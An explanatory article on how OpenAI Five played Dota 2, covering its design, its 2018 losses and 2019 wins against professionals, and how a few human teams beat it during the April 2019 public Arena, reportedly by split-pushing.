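# How human teams beat OpenAI Five at Dota 2, and what its 99.4 percent win rate shows

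## Dota 2, split-pushing and the system called OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a computer system that played the team video game Dota 2. The company OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program plays repeatedly and adjusts itself to earn more reward. It lost to professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, and a few days later it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Twenty-nine teams beat it in those games. One of them won ten times, reportedly by using a tactic called split-pushing.

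One team beat OpenAI Five ten times, which is surprising given its 99.4 percent win rate. That rate covers games against everyone who chose to play, so it doesn't show whether a team that had found the right way to play could beat the system reliably. The answer depends a good deal on how Dota 2 works.

### The game

The game company Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five players, the Radiant and the Dire, hold bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Each base has a large building in the middle called the ancient, and the first team to destroy the other's ancient wins. An ordinary game lasts about 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's full technical account of OpenAI Five.

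Three paths, called the top, middle and bottom lanes, connect the two bases. Every 30 seconds, each base sends a small wave of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, down every lane toward the enemy base. Creeps attack whatever they meet. If no hero intervenes, the two sides' creeps meet and kill each other in roughly equal numbers. If a hero kills one side's wave, the other side's wave keeps walking until it reaches a building.

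The games writer Owen Harsono explains in *Everything You Need to Know About the Dota 2 Map* that each team has three defensive towers in each lane, with the innermost at the edge of its base. Two barracks stand behind that tower. A team that destroys a barracks gets stronger creeps in that lane, and a team that destroys all six gets very strong creeps in every lane. Two last towers guard the ancient, which nobody can damage until both towers are destroyed.

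An attack on a building nearly always begins with a wave of creeps, because a hero can't simply sneak past the front and demolish a base. The second tower in each lane and all the buildings in the base have "backdoor protection", which switches off only when enemy lane creeps come near, according to Dota 2 Wiki's *Effigy buildings*. In a later version of the game, the protection halves the damage and heals the building by 180 points a second, according to Dota 2 Wiki's *Ranged Barracks*.

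Heroes start weak and grow stronger by gaining experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities, and gold, which buys items. They earn both by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and also earn gold by destroying towers. A team usually lets a few "core" heroes, who become very strong late in the game, collect most of the gold, while the "support" heroes get less. A hero who dies returns at the base after a delay, leaving the team one hero short until then.

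Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and fog hides the rest. An enemy hero who steps off the lane into the trees disappears from view and may reappear in the next lane or behind the nearest tower.

Two rules let heroes return to a fight sooner than by walking or waiting to revive. A teleport scroll, a cheap item, takes a hero to any friendly building after three seconds of preparation. Dotacoach's *Town Portal Scroll* adds that when several heroes teleport to the same place in succession, each waits longer than the last, which matters for defense. The other rule, buyback, lets a dead hero pay gold to return at once, at a price that rises with the hero's wealth. WIN.gg's *How does buyback work* gives a price of at least 584 gold for a hero worth 5,000, and more than 5,000 gold in some late games. The hero must then wait eight minutes before buying back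 again, and the next death lasts 25 seconds longer, as Dotabuff's *Let's Talk About Buybacks* (2021) also records. Valve changes such numbers often, so these may differ from the rules of April 2019.

Each team also has a courier, a unit that cannot fight but carries items from the shop to the heroes. Before the game starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a draft. These choices matter a great deal because some groups of heroes win fights early and others need half an hour without fighting first. A hero who can kill a wave of creeps in two seconds is also far more useful for some plans than for others.

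### Split-pushing and the five-hero push

The straightforward way to win is the five-hero push, in which all five heroes move together, force a fight, win it, and destroy buildings while the defenders are dead. OpenAI (2018) named the "5-hero push" among the high-level strategies its system became good at by playing against itself.

In split-pushing, the opposite approach, a team attacks buildings in one part of the map while its opponents are busy in another, and leaves before they can force a fight. Players also call it "rat Dota", sometimes disparagingly. ESTNN's *Dota 2* guide to pushing lanes recommends it against opponents who roam in a group of four or five and keep forcing fights. The best-known example is the Swedish team Alliance, who won the 2013 world championship with it.

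Suppose the Dire are ahead. Their five heroes would win a direct fight, so they gather in the middle lane and march on a Radiant tower. Four Radiant heroes stay behind the tower, killing creeps from a distance and avoiding a fight. The fifth goes alone to the bottom lane, as far from the Dire group as possible.

This hero kills the approaching Dire creeps in a couple of seconds and disappears into the fog. With nothing in their way, the Radiant creeps walk up to the Dire's bottom tower and start hitting it. The hero may come back and hit it too. The Dire now have to choose whether to send heroes to defend the tower.

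They can send one hero home. A support may well lose the duel, since most good split-pushers are strong one against one. A core hero will probably save the tower, but the Radiant wanted to draw a core hero away from the team. In *Dota 2 Split Pushing Guide*, Harsono tells the split-pusher to teleport home then and look for a fight, because one of the enemy's strongest heroes is far from the rest.

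The Dire can also send several heroes. The lone Radiant hero sees or guesses that they are coming and leaves before they arrive. The Dire have then stopped their push in the middle and used up their teleports to kill one wave of creeps. If the other Radiant heroes are waiting at the bottom tower, they kill the defenders one by one as they appear. Dotabuff's *Dealing with Splitpush* (2016) calls this a "feed conveyor" and advises sending at least one hero to the next tower along instead.

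The last choice is to ignore the attack and trade buildings. Whether that works depends on how fast five heroes can take a tower from four defenders and how fast one hero can take an undefended tower. If the Dire need 40 seconds in the middle lane and the lone Radiant hero needs 30 in the bottom lane, the Radiant hero can destroy the bottom tower and teleport home in three seconds, so the Dire face five defenders before they have taken the middle tower. If the two times were reversed, the Dire would come out ahead.

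Whichever they choose, the Radiant hero can do it again with the next wave. In Harsono's experience, taking a tower this way is fairly rare. The tactic works mainly because the threat of losing a tower breaks up a group that would win if it stayed together.

Split-pushing can be beaten. A hero who farms alone across the map takes gold and experience that teammates could have used, so the other four are often weak, and if the split-pusher is caught, they have to fight five opponents. Harsono's rule is to besiege the enemy base only when creeps are already pressing into it in two lanes and are past the river in the third, so that a lone hero has a long way to push before threatening anything. Dotabuff's guide recommends ambushing the split-pusher with as few heroes as necessary, since seeing all five disappear from view would be a warning. It adds that late in the game, losing a lane of barracks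 is better than losing a fight.

All of these responses require a team to make decisions about the whole map several minutes ahead, based partly on guesses about heroes it can't see. Winning an immediate fight is a separate skill, and a team can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other.

### How the system played

Five copies of a single neural network each controlled one of the five heroes. The network had about 159 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. 84 percent of them belonged to an LSTM, a component that carries a running memory from one moment to the next. The copies shared all their parameters, but each kept its own memory, and part of the input told each copy which hero was its own. The copies had no channel for sending messages, but Berner and colleagues pooled part of the processed input across all five, so information specific to one hero's input could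 reach the others.

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the system acted on every fourth frame. That gives 7.5 actions a second for each hero, or about 20,000 in a game. Each action had a type, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and, where needed, a target and a position. Depending on the hero, these combined into an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at any moment.

OpenAI gave the network a separate output for choosing teleport targets. Teleports are much rarer than spells, so if the same output had aimed both, the learning signal from spells would have overwhelmed the signal from teleports. A team needs to teleport to answer a split-push, and the system had comparatively few chances to practice it.

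At each step, every copy of the system received about 16,000 values straight from the game's programming interface instead of reading the screen. These included the positions, health and movement speed of up to 189 units, the time until the next creeps appeared, and the state of every visible item. OpenAI chose this method because drawing the picture for every training game would have multiplied the computing needed many times over. The fog still applied, so when an enemy hero vanished into it, the network received only that hero's last visible state and the time since the sighting.

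Berner and colleagues were careful to give the network only information that a human player could find out, and they do not think the way it received that information biased the comparison much. But the network received the health of its own buildings at every step, while a human has to click around the map to check on a distant tower. So if the system handled a split-push badly, it was not for lack of information about its buildings' health.

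OpenAI Five reacted to unexpected events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human visual reaction time of around 250 milliseconds. The network received four frames at a time and computed its response while the game ran for four more, so it responded 5 to 8 frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, after an event. The 80-millisecond reaction time, 20,000 input values and much smaller network that OpenAI described in June 2018 belong to an earlier version.

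The system learned by self-play, starting from random parameters. It trained against its current self and, in a minority of games, its past versions. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019). It never trained on recordings of human games. OpenAI used human game data only to vary the items in training games, sometimes inserting one that people usually buy for the hero being played.

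OpenAI Five still relied on some human knowledge. OpenAI's staff wrote the reward based on their familiarity with the game, and Berner and colleagues thank a well-known writer of Dota guides for the item lists.

A separate program chose OpenAI Five's heroes in the draft, because the network had trained with random heroes on both sides and never learned to choose them. The program relied on the network's estimate of its chance of winning, which at the start of a game depends mainly on which heroes are on each team. OpenAI computed this estimate in advance for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two five-hero teams from a pool of 17 heroes. At each turn, the program picked the hero that left the best outcome if the opponent replied as well as possible.

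### What OpenAI left out and what it scripted

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes in the game at the time. OpenAI tried training it with as many as 25. Its play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match against OG. OpenAI also removed an eighteenth hero, Lich, after an update changed his abilities.

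The other restriction was on anything that lets one player temporarily control several units. OpenAI banned three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon) and a power-up called the Illusion Rune to avoid the engineering work of supporting them.

This second limit affected split-pushing because illusions and summoned creatures are the safest tools for it. A player can send them to push a lane while the real hero stays out of danger. Harsono lists Manta Style among the best items for split-pushing. Any team that split-pushed against OpenAI Five therefore had to do it mostly with real heroes, who could die. The ban did not cover items that help a hero escape, such as Blink Dagger, which instantly moves its owner a short distance, or Boots of Travel, which allows more frequent teleports to more places. Still, it probably made the system harder to beat by split-pushing, and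 the system's record is little evidence of how it would have coped with many illusions.

Within the game that remained, hand-written rules made some of the decisions:

- Items. Each hero bought a fixed list in a fixed order. A simple rule topped up consumables, such as healing items, until a certain point in the game and then stopped.
- Abilities. Each hero improved its spells on a fixed schedule.
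- Item swaps. A hero can carry more items than it can use at once. A rule kept roughly the most valuable ones ready and left the others in the backpack.
- The courier. A small program steered it.

Buyback was on this list too until December 2018, when OpenAI handed it to the network.

OpenAI had scripted these parts early on and replaced the scripts gradually. Berner and colleagues think the system could have played better without the remaining ones, but saw no reason to go further once it was beating the best humans. A human team that keeps losing towers to a split-pusher can change what it buys. Harsono suggests Boots of Travel for a hero who waits in the base and teleports to the fight when needed. OpenAI Five couldn't adapt this way because the item script had its heroes buy the same things whatever the other team was doing.

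### Exploits, exploitability and robustness

Before the public test, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to learn how far its system was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". It knew that an earlier program it had built for one-on-one Dota 2 would lose to clever strategies, but it didn't know whether the team version would too.

An exploit is a way of playing that a team can repeat to beat a given agent much more often than the agent's general skill would suggest. Any team can win once through luck or unusually good play, but an exploit keeps working, and other people can usually copy it.

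Exploitability measures how well the best possible opponent would do against an agent that doesn't change. This worst case can differ greatly from the agent's average result. If a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and 99 in 100 of its opponents play scissors, it wins 99 percent of its games. It is also as exploitable as a player can be, since anyone who plays paper will beat it every time.

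Robustness is the broadest of these ideas. An agent is robust if it keeps playing well against unfamiliar styles of play or against opponents who are deliberately trying to break it. An agent might cope with thousands of opponents whose styles are unfamiliar and still lose to one team that studies it patiently. A public test with open entry will include many more of those unfamiliar opponents than teams that study the agent.

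## Matches against professional teams, 2018 to 2019

Before the Arena, OpenAI Five mostly played people OpenAI had invited. From August 2018, nearly all of these opponents were current or former professionals, and Berner and colleagues list 20 games against them. OpenAI Five lost five of the first eight, all in August 2018, and won the next twelve.

| Date | Opponent | Results (minutes:seconds) | Choice of heroes |
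|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Won 21:38, won 24:56, lost 35:47 | Draft in the first two games; audience's choice in the third |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | Won 17:00, lost 48:46, lost 38:55 | Draft |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost 52:29 | Preset |
| August 23, 2018 | Chinese veterans | Lost 45:44 | Preset |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 48:57, 48:16 and 31:33 | Preset in the first two games; draft in the third |
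| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | Won 24:29, 25:08, 27:36 and 25:30 | Preset, then draft, then two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | Won 17:11, 31:33 and 28:16 | Draft |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | Won 38:18 and 20:51 | Draft |

The list covers only major matches. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a post on August 21, 2018, that the system had also lost to several non-professional teams the week before. The post appears in The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018).

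Every OpenAI Five win in August took less than 25 minutes, and every loss took more than 35. This fits Berner and colleagues' account of the early versions, which put large group fights ahead of gathering gold. Those versions won quickly if the fights went well, but if the other team avoided fighting early on, OpenAI Five fell far behind and could not recover. Any team that gets a big early lead tends to win sooner, so the game lengths are weak evidence by themselves, but several people who watched the August games described the same weakness.

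### The Benchmark and Team Secret

OpenAI called its public match of August 5 the Benchmark. The five opponents ranked above 99.95 percent of Dota players, and four had played professionally, according to OpenAI (2018). As a warm-up, OpenAI Five beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes. It then won the first two games of the match easily.

The draft gave OpenAI Five a large advantage. After the heroes were chosen for the first game, the network estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent, although human observers thought the teams looked about even. Its estimate for the second game was 76.2 percent. Brockman later acknowledged that professionals did not know which heroes in OpenAI's small pool were strongest. The writer gwern quoted his remark in an online discussion of the matches.

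For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose bad ones. The system's estimated chance of winning was 2.9 percent before the start and rose to 17 percent during the game, but it lost after nearly 36 minutes. Giving the system bad heroes could therefore make it lose, but an ordinary opponent can't choose its heroes.

The Benchmark also gave each hero its own invulnerable courier, whereas a normal team shares one that can be killed. The five couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking when human players would usually have returned to base to recover. Dot Esports described the resulting style as oriented toward playing "as five".

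Four days later, OpenAI Five played three private games against Team Secret, then the fourth-ranked professional team. It won the first in 17 minutes and lost the other two. Brockman wrote that Secret "adjusted to Five's playstyle" during the first game and "crushed" OpenAI Five over the match as a whole.

This match is the best evidence from before the Arena that a strong team could learn to beat the system quickly. But it was only three games, and Brockman did not say what Secret changed. The AI researcher Mike Cook noticed the same tendency more generally, writing in comments that gwern collected that teams and players who get many attempts "find ways to crack the AI open".

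### The loss to paiN Gaming

OpenAI Five next played on the main stage of The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship, in Vancouver. Its first opponent there was paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team that had already been eliminated in the tournament's group stage (GosuGamers, *PaiN Gaming eliminated from The International 2018*).

This time there was no draft. *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* (gabhernandez, 2018) reports that a third party chose both line-ups to make the game even, and a coin flip decided which side of the map each team would defend. The Register reports instead that OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on the heroes.

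At the start, three of OpenAI Five's heroes walked in circles while the Brazilian team, paiN, explored the map, and paiN got the first kill. About a third of the way through, OpenAI Five began to win fights and took a small lead in gold. But it did not press that lead and kept losing towers, as Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) describes. It won most of the group fights and ended the game with 45 kills to paiN's 41.

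Some of OpenAI Five's trouble came from Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team. Killing Roshan takes several heroes and a lot of time, and the reward is gold and an item that revives its holder once. OpenAI Five's heroes lingered outside Roshan's lair, leaving the rest of the map open, and Cook saw them give up part of their own base to go after it. TechTheLead thought this let paiN catch up.

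Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* traces the habit to training. At first the heroes died when they attacked Roshan, so the network learned to avoid him. OpenAI then gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that he was sometimes weak enough to kill. The network overcorrected, and its heroes wasted time checking Roshan's health and attacked whenever they saw a chance.

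By 43 minutes, paiN had destroyed more buildings and was ahead on gold. OpenAI Five had also begun to waste important spells. With no enemy nearby, its Death Prophet hero cast its strongest spell, which does a lot of damage in group fights but takes a long time to recharge. In the last big fight, paiN killed all five opposing heroes and then destroyed the ancient. Berner and colleagues give the length of the game as 52:29, while OpenAI's post *The International 2018* (2018) gives "around 51 minutes". In that post, OpenAI attributes the defeat to "high-level strategic pushes" by the human players.

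### The loss to the Chinese veterans

The next day's opponents were stars of Chinese Dota playing under the name Big God. They included Luo "Ferrari_430" Feichi and Zhang "xiao8" Ning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five return to face reigning Dota 2 champions OG*. Three of the five had previously played together on a competitive team. Big God's players had won an average of about $1 million each in tournaments, compared with $350,000 for paiN's players.

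OpenAI had changed the system's rewards overnight. Filip Wolski, an OpenAI engineer, told The Register (*Game over, machines*, 2018) that the team had lowered the rewards for things like kills and gold, hoping the system would concentrate more on winning.

OpenAI Five played more aggressively. It attacked the towers within two minutes and led by nine kills to four early on. The humans lost more towers but kept gathering gold, and at 23 minutes the two sides were about level on kills and towers. Nearly two thirds of the way through the game, OpenAI Five lost two towers while fighting Roshan. The humans' gold lead kept growing, and they used the gold to buy better items and win the later fights.

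Even so, OpenAI Five had a good opportunity at about 40 minutes, which an anonymous viewer described in gwern's discussion of the match. It had just won a large fight, and all five of its heroes were alive, while the human team had only Lich left. The viewer thought all five should have attacked the barracks in the middle lane, but only three did, while Axe and Lion chased Lich toward the top of the map.

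OpenAI Five's heroes killed Lich, which left no human hero alive for a few seconds. Then all five humans bought back. Lion returned in time for OpenAI Five to fight four against five under the humans' tower, but Axe had gone to the top lane. OpenAI Five lost the game about five minutes later. Its mistake here was to split up when a five-hero push might have won.

### Did split-pushing decide either game?

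The humans probably did not win by having a lone hero repeatedly draw defenders away and escape, since none of the match reports describes this. They did not win by avoiding fights either. The paiN game had 86 kills in about 52 minutes, and in both games the humans won the fights at the end.

The losses did have something in common with split-pushing, because OpenAI Five spent its time on fights and on Roshan while the humans took buildings and gold elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* noted that OpenAI Five usually kept up on kills but very rarely on gold, and fell behind when it had to move around the map and complete objectives. Split-pushing would have targeted this weakness, but neither human team seems to have built its whole plan around it.

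PC Gamer also reported that both teams, for fun, trapped OpenAI Five's heroes in situations the system had not learned to escape. This seems closer to an exploit than anything else in the two games, but it did not decide either of them.

It is harder to judge how close the games were. OpenAI wrote that its system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both, but did not explain how it reached that figure. The obvious source would be the network's own estimate of its chance of winning, but Brockman said OpenAI had no reliable estimates for these games because it had probably stopped training that part of the network to improve its play. The reports of level scores in the middle of both games are better evidence that they were close.

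### Why it lost

OpenAI pointed out that its opponents were much better than those at the Benchmark, and that a third party had provided the line-ups. It had also replaced the five invulnerable couriers with a single one that could die, but it denied that this change caused the losses. It said the system needed more training, bug fixes and less scripted logic.

Team Secret had beaten OpenAI Five twice while the system still had five couriers and chose its own heroes. The system could therefore lose to a top team without either handicap, which supports OpenAI's view that the opponents were simply stronger.

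The courier change may still have done harm. OpenAI began training with one courier only four or five days before the paiN match, and expected a temporary drop in performance. In the same week it moved the system to a new version of Dota 2 with new items and abilities. Jonathan Raiman, a researcher at OpenAI, told Synced that the system might not have adapted fully to the new courier rule, and Synced wrote in its longer history of the project that the switch made the system worse. Cook, who watched the paiN game, found the system much less aggressive than before and thought it seemed weaker than at the Benchmark. OpenAI was probably right that its system would have lost anyway, but there is little reason to think the change did no harm.

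The preset line-ups took away the large drafting advantage that OpenAI Five had at the Benchmark. In October, it won two games against Team Lithium with line-ups from The International, but each took more than 48 minutes. The third game, which had a draft, took 31 minutes. By January the difference had gone, and OpenAI Five beat SG Esports in about 25 minutes with either a preset line-up or a draft.

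Raiman said that before the match, most of the OpenAI team put the chance of beating paiN at 30 to 40 percent. Susan Zhang, another researcher, told Synced that the experiments and training needed more time than the team had.

Berner and colleagues recall that the shortage of time also led the team to try risky changes to the training settings in the last few days, hoping for a surprising improvement. They repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each round of training moves the network's parameters. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a bad way to choose such settings. They did not measure how much the changes hurt the system, and they had thought it was weaker than the best humans even before making them.

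### What changed by April 2019

OpenAI credited the later victories mainly to more training. It trained the version that played OG with eight times as much computing power as the one that lost in Vancouver. The later version had played 45,000 years of Dota against itself, up from about 10,000 for the earlier one.

On August 26, three days after the second loss, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory component, which took the whole network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. Over the following months, OpenAI gave the network more information, such as when Roshan would next appear, and let it use healing items on teammates and decide for itself when to buy back. It also learned to use Bottle and Divine Rapier, two items that the Benchmark rules had banned.

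The later versions also gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still relied heavily on large group fights, but when they were behind they avoided fighting and gathered gold instead. This directly improved on the weakness of the previous summer. The two long wins over Team Lithium were the first wins in the list to last more than 25 minutes.

OpenAI measured the overall improvement by playing the April 2019 version against the August 2018 version, and the newer version won 99.9 percent of the games. It had an advantage because the games used the latest rules, which only the newer version had trained on. But that advantage is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, and the private matches are also evidence of improvement.

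Those matches give few clues about split-pushing. Alliance, the club best known for it, lost to OpenAI Five three times in February 2019. But Berner and colleagues list only the results, so it isn't clear whether Alliance tried the tactic.

### OG's unusual draft

OG were the reigning world champions when they played OpenAI Five in April 2019, though they were no longer the best team in the world. The blogger Irpan (2019) noted that one site ranked them eleventh, but thought this mattered little because OpenAI Five had already beaten several other professional teams.

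According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG thought OpenAI Five was weak against early surprise attacks and unable to cope with randomness, so the team chose its heroes for the first game to exploit this. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen played Riki, an assassin who can turn invisible, in the middle lane, an unusual lane for that hero. Sébastien "7ckngMad" Debs played Viper and cut creep waves, killing the enemy's creeps before they reached the front, much as a split-pusher does.

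The plan worked for a while. After about five minutes OG quickly killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes, and the network's estimate of its chance of winning fell. Vazquez (2019), in *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers*, called the game back-and-forth for most of its length. But OpenAI Five kept winning the group fights, often with heroes who survived with very little health. At about 18 minutes it killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered all five of its own in the middle lane and pushed. Its estimated chance of winning rose to 95 percent, and the game ended 20 minutes later.

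OG's draft may have considerably reduced its chance of winning. OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent after OG's first choice, and again after its second and third. By the same estimates, OG's last two choices, including Riki, were the best available.

Those estimates came from training games in which OpenAI Five played both sides, so they could be wrong about heroes whom humans play differently. Berner and colleagues give Riki as an example. They also mention Earthshaker, whom the system rated poorly because it had trouble with the geometry of one of his spells. He might be much more valuable to a human team than estimated.

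OG's failure provides little evidence about whether cutting creep waves or split-pushing could work, because OG tried one untested combination of heroes and tactics, once, with a draft that may have been weak. OpenAI Five led the second game from the start and was destroying barracks by 17 minutes. OG surrendered soon afterward.

Observers still saw weaknesses. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* suggested that the system still preferred short-term strategies and that OG might have done better without falling behind early. Irpan could not tell whether the system's habit of buying back early was clever or just strange. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, thought the way it handled vision and fog had exploitable flaws.

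### How much a few games can show

The wins of 2018 and 2019 are good evidence that OpenAI Five could beat excellent players who had little or no practice against it. They came against four different teams, and luck is unlikely to explain twelve in a row, though that run is consistent with losing as many as one game in five.

But finding an exploit usually takes many attempts, and no team on the list played more than four games. A professional team with two games also has good reasons to play in the style it knows best, and if it experiments, as OG did, it has no time to improve on what it tried. Some teams may not have taken the matches very seriously. Ramadani, in *OpenAI next TI champions?*, thought OG looked as if they were having fun.

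When asked after the match, Sundstein said he was sure OG could win at least one game out of five, and that after 50 games they would "start winning very very reliably". The captain had just lost and may well have been too optimistic about a rematch. Still, Team Secret had gone from losing in 17 minutes to winning twice on the same day, though against a much weaker version of the system.

Berner and colleagues acknowledged that one match against OG, the world champions, could not show how the system would handle everything human players might try. Irpan expected someone in the public test to find a simple trick that worked. Most players in the test would be far worse than OG, but there would be many more of them, and Irpan thought that would matter more than skill.

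## The public Arena of April 2019: rules and results

OpenAI had good reason to expect the public to find weaknesses in OpenAI Five that invited professionals had missed, because this had happened with its one-on-one Dota 2 bot in August 2017. In the one-on-one game, a player wins by killing the other's hero twice or destroying a tower. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat the professional player Arteezy ten games to none. It then won six straight games against Sumail, the top one-on-one player, who called it unbeatable.

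OpenAI set up the bot at The International that week and let people try to beat it in any way they could. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- Leading creeps away. The challenger drew the bot's creeps into a chase as soon as they appeared, before they could walk down the lane. After several waves, dozens of creeps were following the challenger around the map, and the bot's undefended tower slowly fell.
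- Buying speed. Two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, made the challenger's hero much faster than the bot's at the start. That allowed a quick first kill, and the challenger then needed only one more.
- Early spells. Some players killed the bot at level one by hitting it three to five times in quick succession with the same spell. OpenAI described only this method as needing a lot of skill.

OpenAI did not report how many of the 1,000 games the bot lost. It knew how to fix the bot's faults one at a time. Earlier that week, the professional Pajkatt had beaten the bot by buying an early Magic Wand, a healing item that the bot had never faced, and OpenAI had added the purchase to the training games. But it thought the five-player game would need a system that could cope with "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

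Irpan based his prediction of a simple trick against OpenAI Five partly on this episode, although the public had played an older version of the bot.

### The purpose of the Arena

OpenAI wanted the Arena to show whether anyone could reliably beat OpenAI Five. While the Arena was running, Brockman divided this into two questions, reported in Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players But Lose* (2019): whether top teams could learn to beat OpenAI Five consistently, and whether anyone could find exploits that let even low-ranked teams win.

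These questions can have different answers. The 2017 bot lost both to a difficult sequence of spells and to tricks that seem to have been much easier. If OpenAI Five had only weaknesses that were difficult to exploit, a few excellent teams might beat it repeatedly while everyone else kept losing.

The test was also a change of direction for its developers. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman said the team had concentrated on reaching the highest level of play and being competitive with professionals. He described the mood before the Arena as a mix of anticipation and fear.

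### How it worked

The Arena opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, April 18, and closed at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday, April 21, after 78 hours. Registration had begun on April 13, the day of the match against OG, according to Player.One. OpenAI asked people to register so that it could provide enough servers in each region. Results went automatically to a public leaderboard.

Players could choose between two modes. In competitive mode, a human team played against OpenAI Five. In cooperative mode, people played alongside copies of the network, which controlled the team's remaining heroes. OpenAI had never trained the system to play with humans and was surprised by how well it did.

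The restrictions were much the same as in the OG match, including the pool of 17 heroes. Player.One reports that teams could not ban heroes, which is allowed in ordinary professional drafts. A human team could therefore keep OpenAI Five from choosing its favorite heroes only by picking them first.

OpenAI Five did not learn from any of these games. David Farhi, one of its developers, explained during the Arena that OpenAI had exported a frozen model a few days earlier. Training continued elsewhere, but the team did not expect to install a newer version because the improvement would have been too small to justify the technical risk. Farhi added that human games would have made almost no difference to training, since the system played millions of games against itself. GamesBeat reports that all the Arena games together amounted to about as much play as 12 minutes of training.

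Every team therefore faced the same opponent, and a strategy that worked on Thursday was likely to work again on Sunday. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that human teams exploited this by repeating their most successful strategies. Players knew the system was not changing. "The bots are locked," wrote Niklas "Wagamama" Högström, a Swedish Dota player whom Sputnik quotes. Others compared notes on Reddit and the chat service Discord, and some streamed their games, so a team could study the system without playing it.

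The average player spent only about two and a half hours in the Arena, enough for three or four full games, although one person played for nearly 30 hours. OpenAI's developers said they could not leave the Arena open because they would have had to train OpenAI Five further after every update to Dota 2.

### The count

Berner and colleagues give most of the final figures. The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* separates the games OpenAI Five won outright from those the humans abandoned. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduces OpenAI's announcement of the cooperative total.

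| What OpenAI counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Competitive games | 7,257 |
| Games OpenAI Five won outright | 4,075 |
| Games the human team abandoned | 3,140 |
| Games OpenAI Five lost | 42 |
| Human teams in competitive mode | 3,193 |
| Human teams that won at least once | 29 |
| Cooperative games | 35,466 |

OpenAI counted the abandoned games as wins, for a total of 7,215 wins and a win rate of 99.4 percent. Each team played slightly more than two games on average.

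The abandoned games make up 43 percent of the competitive total, so it matters how OpenAI counted them. Berner and colleagues explain that people often left when they were losing, and that some left straight after the draft because they disliked their heroes. OpenAI Five never left a game. If OpenAI had excluded every abandoned game, a team could have avoided a recorded defeat by leaving just before it lost.

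This rule is sensible for games that the humans were clearly losing. It is harder to defend for a team that left after the draft, since nobody knows how that game would have gone. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the total probably includes a few games that people left for technical or personal reasons. But the rule has little effect on the win rate, since OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the 4,117 games that were not abandoned, or 99.0 percent.

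### The human wins

Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first team to win, six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened. The win came in the 459th game, according to GamesBeat and The Verge. The game lasted about 45 minutes, and Alpha Red had 34 kills to OpenAI Five's 24.

Right after describing this win, ONE Esports mentions "allegations of cheating from the human players' side". It doesn't say who made the allegations, what the alleged cheating was, or whether anyone investigated. The allegations may not have concerned Alpha Red, and the wording could also mean that human players made them. This is too little to cast doubt on the result. OpenAI announced 42 losses when the Arena closed and gave the same number in its technical account.

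More human wins followed slowly. WIN.gg counts three in the first 1,000 games. By April 20, when Sputnik published its article, OpenAI Five had won 1,923 games and lost 9, and Brockman said nobody had yet beaten it twice in a row. Humans won 33 of the remaining 5,325 games.

That is about five wins per thousand games up to then and six per thousand afterward. The early numbers are too small to show much of a trend, and a single team won about ten of the later games. Without that team's games, the later rate falls to about four per thousand. So the totals don't show that players in general were learning to beat the system.

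The team with ten wins got them in a row, reportedly by split-pushing. Player.One gives its leader's username as "ainodehna". According to GamesBeat, four teams won two games in a row and three teams won three in a row. Engadget mentions only the three teams with three wins each, while WIN.gg says just two teams had streaks of three to ten games.

The winning streaks GamesBeat reported conflict with Berner and colleagues' figure of 29 winning teams. If the four teams that won twice in a row include all those with longer streaks, those four won at least 18 games: ten, three, three and two. The other 25 teams won at least one each, for a total of at least 43, but humans won only 42 games.

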